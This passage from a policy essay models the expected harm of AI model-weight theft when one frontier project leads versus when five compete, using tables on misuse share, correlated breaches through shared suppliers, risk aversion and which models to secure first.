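A theft shifts power from the victim to the thief and can also lead to misuse of the stolen model, such as a cyberattack. The shift of power is much smaller in the diffused world. By the earlier estimates, a thief who already uses the best open-weight model gains two months of general ability from a theft, while a lone leader's rival gains 17 months. If harm is proportional to the months gained, a theft in the diffused world does 12% as much harm. If harm is instead proportional to the total advantage over the life of the copy, it does 1.4% as much. Both figures are below 15%, so the expected harm from thefts that only shift power is lower in the diffused world, though only slightly lower if the 12% figure is right. A theft also takes away a lone leader's slack for safety work, which close competitors mostly don't have, and this widens the gap a little.

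Misuse can do the same harm in both worlds if the thief could not otherwise get a model above the capability threshold. The table shows how adding misuse changes the example. The total harm of a theft from the lone leader stays at 100, and only the share that comes from misuse varies.

| Share of that harm due to misuse | Expected cost, one project | Expected cost, five projects (shift of power 12% as harmful) | Expected cost, five projects (shift of power 1.4% as harmful) |
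|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 7.9 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 10 | 13.8 | 7.6 |
| 20% | 10 | 19.8 | 14.2 |
| 50% | 10 | 37.6 | 34.1 |
| 100% | 10 | 67.2 | 67.2 |

Breaches have the higher expected cost in the diffused world once misuse accounts for about 4% of the harm on the 12% estimate, or 14% on the 1.4% estimate. A fairly small share of misuse is enough to reverse the answer because theft is more likely in the diffused world, which increases all the expected harm from misuse.

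Open-weight models weaken this result. If attackers in the diffused world could do half the damage with a model they can download, the theft adds only the other half, and the break-even shares rise to about 8% and 28%. If they could do all of it, misuse no longer affects the comparison.

The table also treats every thief as both a rival power and a criminal. A state that steals a model and guards its copy mainly shifts power, while a gang mainly misuses the model. Suppose the chance of theft by a state is still 10% for the lone project and 20% for each of the five, and the chance of theft by criminals is 1% for the lone project and 4% for each of the five. The five projects together then have an 18% chance of losing a model to criminals. If the shift of power does 100 units of harm in the concentrated world and 1.4 in the diffused one, expected harm is higher in the diffused world only if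 criminal misuse would do at least 52 units of harm. On the 12% estimate, 12 units would be enough.

The answer depends a good deal on whether states keep stolen models to themselves. If a state's copy leaks, the high chance of theft by states also applies to misuse, and the figures in the table apply again.

Some readers will also disagree about whether the shift of power is a harm or a benefit. Anyone who thinks a theft from a lone leader would prevent a dictatorship should count part of that shift as a benefit. This further lowers the expected cost of breaches in the concentrated world, so even less misuse is needed for breaches in the diffused world to have the higher expected cost.

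### Is one project harder to rob than five?

The 10% and 20% in the example are guesses, and there is little evidence to replace them. Even if we assume that no thefts have gone undetected or unreported, five leading developers over four years give only twenty project-years without a theft. At the 95% confidence level, that record is consistent with a chance of almost 14% per project per year.

Hadshar and Davidson's Forethought note on merging the Western projects left open whether a single project's better security would outweigh the stronger motive to steal from it. They were unsure partly because some weak points, such as separate security systems, increase with the number of projects, while others increase with the number of employees and buildings. Replacing three companies of 100 employees each with a national project of 1,000 would put more people in a position to leak the model.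 If the government instead required strong security from five separate projects, each would need to reduce its chance of theft to about 2% for their combined risk to match that of a single project with a 10% chance.

Competition, however, may make each project in a crowded field easier to steal from than a lone one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites a finding that fragmented industries shift towards speed, and that shift may come partly at the expense of security. This is a plausible reason for assuming 20% instead of 10%, but the finding is not about theft.

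Critics of the note replied that security falls to the level of the weakest project. Scher, one of these critics, expected a government project to care about security at least as much as the average company does, while some companies would care less and be easier to steal from. Scher gave an example, with numbers Scher called made up, in which a thief has a 50% chance of stealing from one central project. Against three separate projects, the thief has to divide its effort, which might lower the chance to 33% each, but the chance of at least one success is 70%.

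For a given average risk per project, the chance of at least one theft is lowest when all the projects are equally secure. If five projects each have a 20% chance of theft, the chance of at least one theft is 67%. If four of them have a 10% chance and the fifth has 60%, the average is the same, but the chance of at least one theft rises to 74%. Security does seem to vary between projects. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to protecting their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment.

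Scher's figures depend on how much a thief loses by dividing its effort. If a third of the effort gave a third of the chance in each short period, the chance against each of the three projects would be about 21% and the total would still be 50%, so the number of projects would make no difference. Scher's 33% means that the thief loses less than that, which seems reasonable for a state whose teams can work separately, but less so for a small group that can make only one serious attempt. Against five equally secure projects, such a group has a 20% chance of success, well below 67%.

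Even if we accept a 50% chance of theft from a central project and a 70% chance from three projects, the three projects have the lower expected harm unless a theft from one of them does at least about 71% (50/70) as much harm as a theft from the central project. Scher concluded that three projects are worse by assuming that they have similar capabilities and that losing any of their models would be about as bad as losing the central one. Scher acknowledged that equal capability is a bad assumption, but thought people who favour several projects as a way to balance power have to make it. That seems fair, but if the least secure company is also a year behind, a thief may gain nothing by stealing its model.

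Five projects may also not need to be as secure as one central project, as long as all five can keep out the thieves who matter. This argument is reasonable for criminals, whom several companies might manage to stop, but less convincing for the most capable states, which perhaps nobody can stop.

Another objection is that Hadshar and Davidson compared the two worlds at the same date, when a central project would have more resources and probably a better model. On this view, they should have compared models of equal capability. A model that can automate AI research is equally useful to a thief whoever built it, so the motive to steal it is the same, and better security gives the central project the lower expected cost from breaches. The central project's faster progress would count as a separate drawback.

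This is a better way to compare the harm of a theft, but the conclusion about how likely a theft is has two problems. First, a government that merges its companies shows its rivals that it thinks AI will decide the balance of power, so they may try harder to steal its model, even if that model is no more capable than a separate company's. Second, faster progress leaves less time for security. Suppose strong defences take 18 months to build. If a central project reaches a dangerous capability in 12 months, it will have a dangerous model for six months before its defences are ready. If separate companies take 24 months, their defences could be ready six months early, but they would have to start now, and competing companies might not. It is also uncertain whether a merger would speed up progress, since a central project might be more bureaucratic or might stop to investigate signs of danger.

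The best number of projects could lie between one and many. In a later comment in the discussion of Forethought's note, apparently one of its authors judged that two projects were probably better overall than one, and also better than six. That judgement took into account race dynamics and power as well as theft. The formula gives some support for preferring two projects to six. If each project has a 20% chance of theft, the chance of at least one theft is 36% with two projects and 74% with six.

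### Thefts with a shared cause

The companies' defences are not really independent, because they share some suppliers. In March 2026, attackers breached Mercor, a start-up that recruits experts to produce training data. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), the attackers may have obtained details of how several of these companies choose and label their data and train their models. Meta paused its work with Mercor, while OpenAI investigated but continued its projects. A hacking group then began auctioning the stolen data. Nobody reported stolen weights, so this case concerns algorithmic secrets, but it shows how one breach could expose several competitors at once.

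A shared cause changes the chance of at least one theft even if each project's own chance stays at 20%. In the middle row of the table, a failure at a common supplier has a 10% chance of exposing all five models, and the rest of each project's risk is independent.

| How the thefts are related | Chance of at least one | Chance of losing all five | Expected number of thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 67% | 0.03% | 1 |
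| Partly through a shared supplier | 50% | 10% | 1 |
| All or none | 20% | 20% | 1 |

If only the first theft does harm, correlation between thefts lowers the expected harm in the diffused world. The break-even ratio rises from 15% to 20% with the shared supplier, and to 50% if the five projects always lose their models together, because the five then carry the same risk as one project with a 20% chance of theft.

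But this holds only if the risk from the supplier replaces some other risk. If it adds to the original 20%, each project's chance of theft rises to 28%, and the chance of at least one theft rises from 67% to about 70%. Losing all five models also matters if the thief can combine their strengths, or if different thieves end up with different models.

*Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) cites Böhme and Kataria, who held that cyber incidents at different firms are either positively correlated or uncorrelated. Negative correlation is rare. Model theft could be a partial exception once a theft becomes public. Banerjee expects laboratories to tighten their security in response, and if the victim's competitors do so too, one theft makes the next less likely. An undetected theft has no such effect, and the thief may be able to use the same method elsewhere.

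### Repeated thefts and shrinking leads

Over several years, theft becomes nearly certain in a crowded field. If the chances in the example are annual, the lone project has a 27% chance of losing a model at least once in three years, and the five projects have a 96% chance. The break-even ratio rises from 15% to 28%, because the chance with five projects has almost nowhere left to go. That is an advantage for the diffused world only if later thefts add nothing. To allow for later thefts, let D be the harm of the first theft and r the fraction of that harm which each later one adds. Within a single year,

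expected cost = D × [P + r × (N × p − P)]

where P is the chance of at least one theft and N × p is the expected number of thefts. If r is one half, the break-even ratio falls to 12%. If every theft does as much harm as the first, it falls to 10%. Over three years, that last figure stays at 10%, since the expected number of thefts is three with five projects and 0.3 with one. A thief who publishes the weights brings r close to zero, while r might be near one if each theft equips another extortion gang.

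The gain from a second theft also differs between the two worlds. In the earlier example, a year after the first theft, a thief working at half the lone leader's speed was eight months behind, so a second theft would gain it only six months, compared with 16 from the first. In the diffused world, someone who depends on open-weight models gains about two months each time, because those models stay roughly the same distance behind the frontier. The difference between the worlds therefore narrows from eightfold for the first theft to threefold for the second.

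A lone leader's lead can also shrink without any theft, which reduces the harm a breach can do in the concentrated world. Suppose a theft in the diffused world gains the thief two months. If harm is proportional to months gained, a theft from the lone leader has to gain more than about 13 months for the concentrated world to have the higher expected cost. If harm follows the total advantage over the copy's life, about five months is enough. In *AI 2027*, China lags by six months, so a theft gains it five months after allowing one month to get the model running. That is right at the lower threshold and far below the higher one. The concentrated world therefore has the higher expected cost only if the leader's lead is long or the months in it contain an unusual amount of research.

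### Rare disasters and frequent losses

Expected cost treats a 10% chance of losing 100 as equal to a certain loss of 10. Many people would prefer the certain loss, especially if a loss of 100 meant a permanent dictatorship or millions of deaths. One simple way to express this aversion to risk is to square the harm before multiplying it by its chance, so that a loss ten times as large counts a hundred times as much. The break-even ratio then becomes its own square root:

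break-even ratio with squared harm = √(10% / 67%) ≈ 39%

A risk-averse reader would accept the diffused world even if its first theft did up to 39% as much harm as a theft from the lone leader. On the earlier estimates of 12% and 1.4%, risk aversion makes a shift of power much worse in the concentrated world. Squaring the harm doesn't change the comparison for misuse that does the same harm in both worlds, so five projects are still 6.7 times worse than one. Risk aversion is therefore no reason to prefer the diffused world for someone who worries most about an engineered pandemic rather than a lost military lead.

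Shared suppliers matter more when harm is squared. Suppose each theft from one of the five projects does 10 units of harm and the harms add up. The expected cost is 10 whether the thefts are independent or simultaneous, the same as for the lone project. With squared harm, the expected cost is 180 if the thefts are independent, 500 if the thefts always happen together and 1,000 for the lone project. For a cautious reader, part of the advantage of having many projects is that the losses come separately, and a shared supplier removes some of that advantage.

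Squaring is an arbitrary choice, and a stronger aversion would raise the break-even ratio further. Squaring also makes sense only for losses that people can't recover from. A government that expects many small commercial thefts over the years can add up the losses.

### What to protect first

The value of better security is the expected cost it removes. The table compares several improvements, again counting only the first theft as harmful.

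| Setting | Improvement | Chance of at least one theft | Harm of the theft | Expected cost removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone project | Its risk falls from 10% to 5% | 10% → 5% | 100 | 5 |
| Five projects, small shift of power | One project's risk falls from 20% to 10% | 67% → 63% | 15 | 0.6 |
| Five projects, small shift of power | All five do the same | 67% → 41% | 15 | 3.9 |
| Five projects, misuse as harmful as with a lone leader | All five do the same | 67% → 41% | 100 | 26 |

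In a concentrated world, it makes sense to give the leader's models, including older ones, the strongest protection, because much of the balance of power may depend on them. If the leader is 18 months ahead and a thief copies a model that is six months out of date, the thief still gains 11 months, allowing for a month's delay. In a crowded field, a model that old would be of little use because a better one would be available to download.

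People disagree about whether extra security spending would help against a state. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage uses "security doomer" for someone who thinks that developers can't protect AI systems from sophisticated states, or that trying would slow research too much to be worthwhile. Brundage finds this view reasonable, since attackers have many ways in and need to succeed only once, but argues that model weights are worth defending. If the doomers are right, extra spending barely reduces the expected cost of theft by states, and the main reason to spend more is to keep out criminals.

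Securing weights could also do harm, because it may give rivals more reason to race, as *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* argues. This matters most when one project leads, because there is a large lead to win. Among five near-equal projects, security against criminals would have little effect on who wins, so this objection hardly applies.

In a diffused world, protecting every model equally would waste money. A company might have an old public model no better than ones anyone can download, a public model that can carry out attacks no open-weight model can, and an internal model that speeds up its own research. It should protect the last two first, because a thief has no good substitute for them. A model above a misuse threshold needs strong protection even if four competitors have similar models, as long as none of those models is available to criminals. Once a comparable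 model is free to download, the company can spend the money elsewhere.

No company can do this well alone. In the table, one project that halves its risk removes 0.6 units of expected cost, but five that do so together remove 3.9, more than five times as much. Securing one project reduces the expected cost more when the others are secure, because a thief who fails there has fewer other targets. Google DeepMind (2025) called this a collective-action problem, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says that the company's precautions protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. The framework also allows Google to judge its security adequate if it at least matches what others apply to similar models. If every developer followed that rule, they could all keep their security at a low level and justify it by citing each other.

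Anthropic similarly worries that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore separates the measures it plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry. This leaves a gap in protection against theft, which a government could fill by requiring minimum security from every developer whose model is above a misuse threshold.

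Security improvements should usually start with the weakest of these developers. In the example with four projects at 10% and one at 60%, lowering the weakest project's risk by one percentage point reduces the chance of at least one theft by 0.66 points. The same improvement at one of the others reduces it by 0.29 points. Getting from 60% to 50% is probably also easier than getting from 10% to zero.
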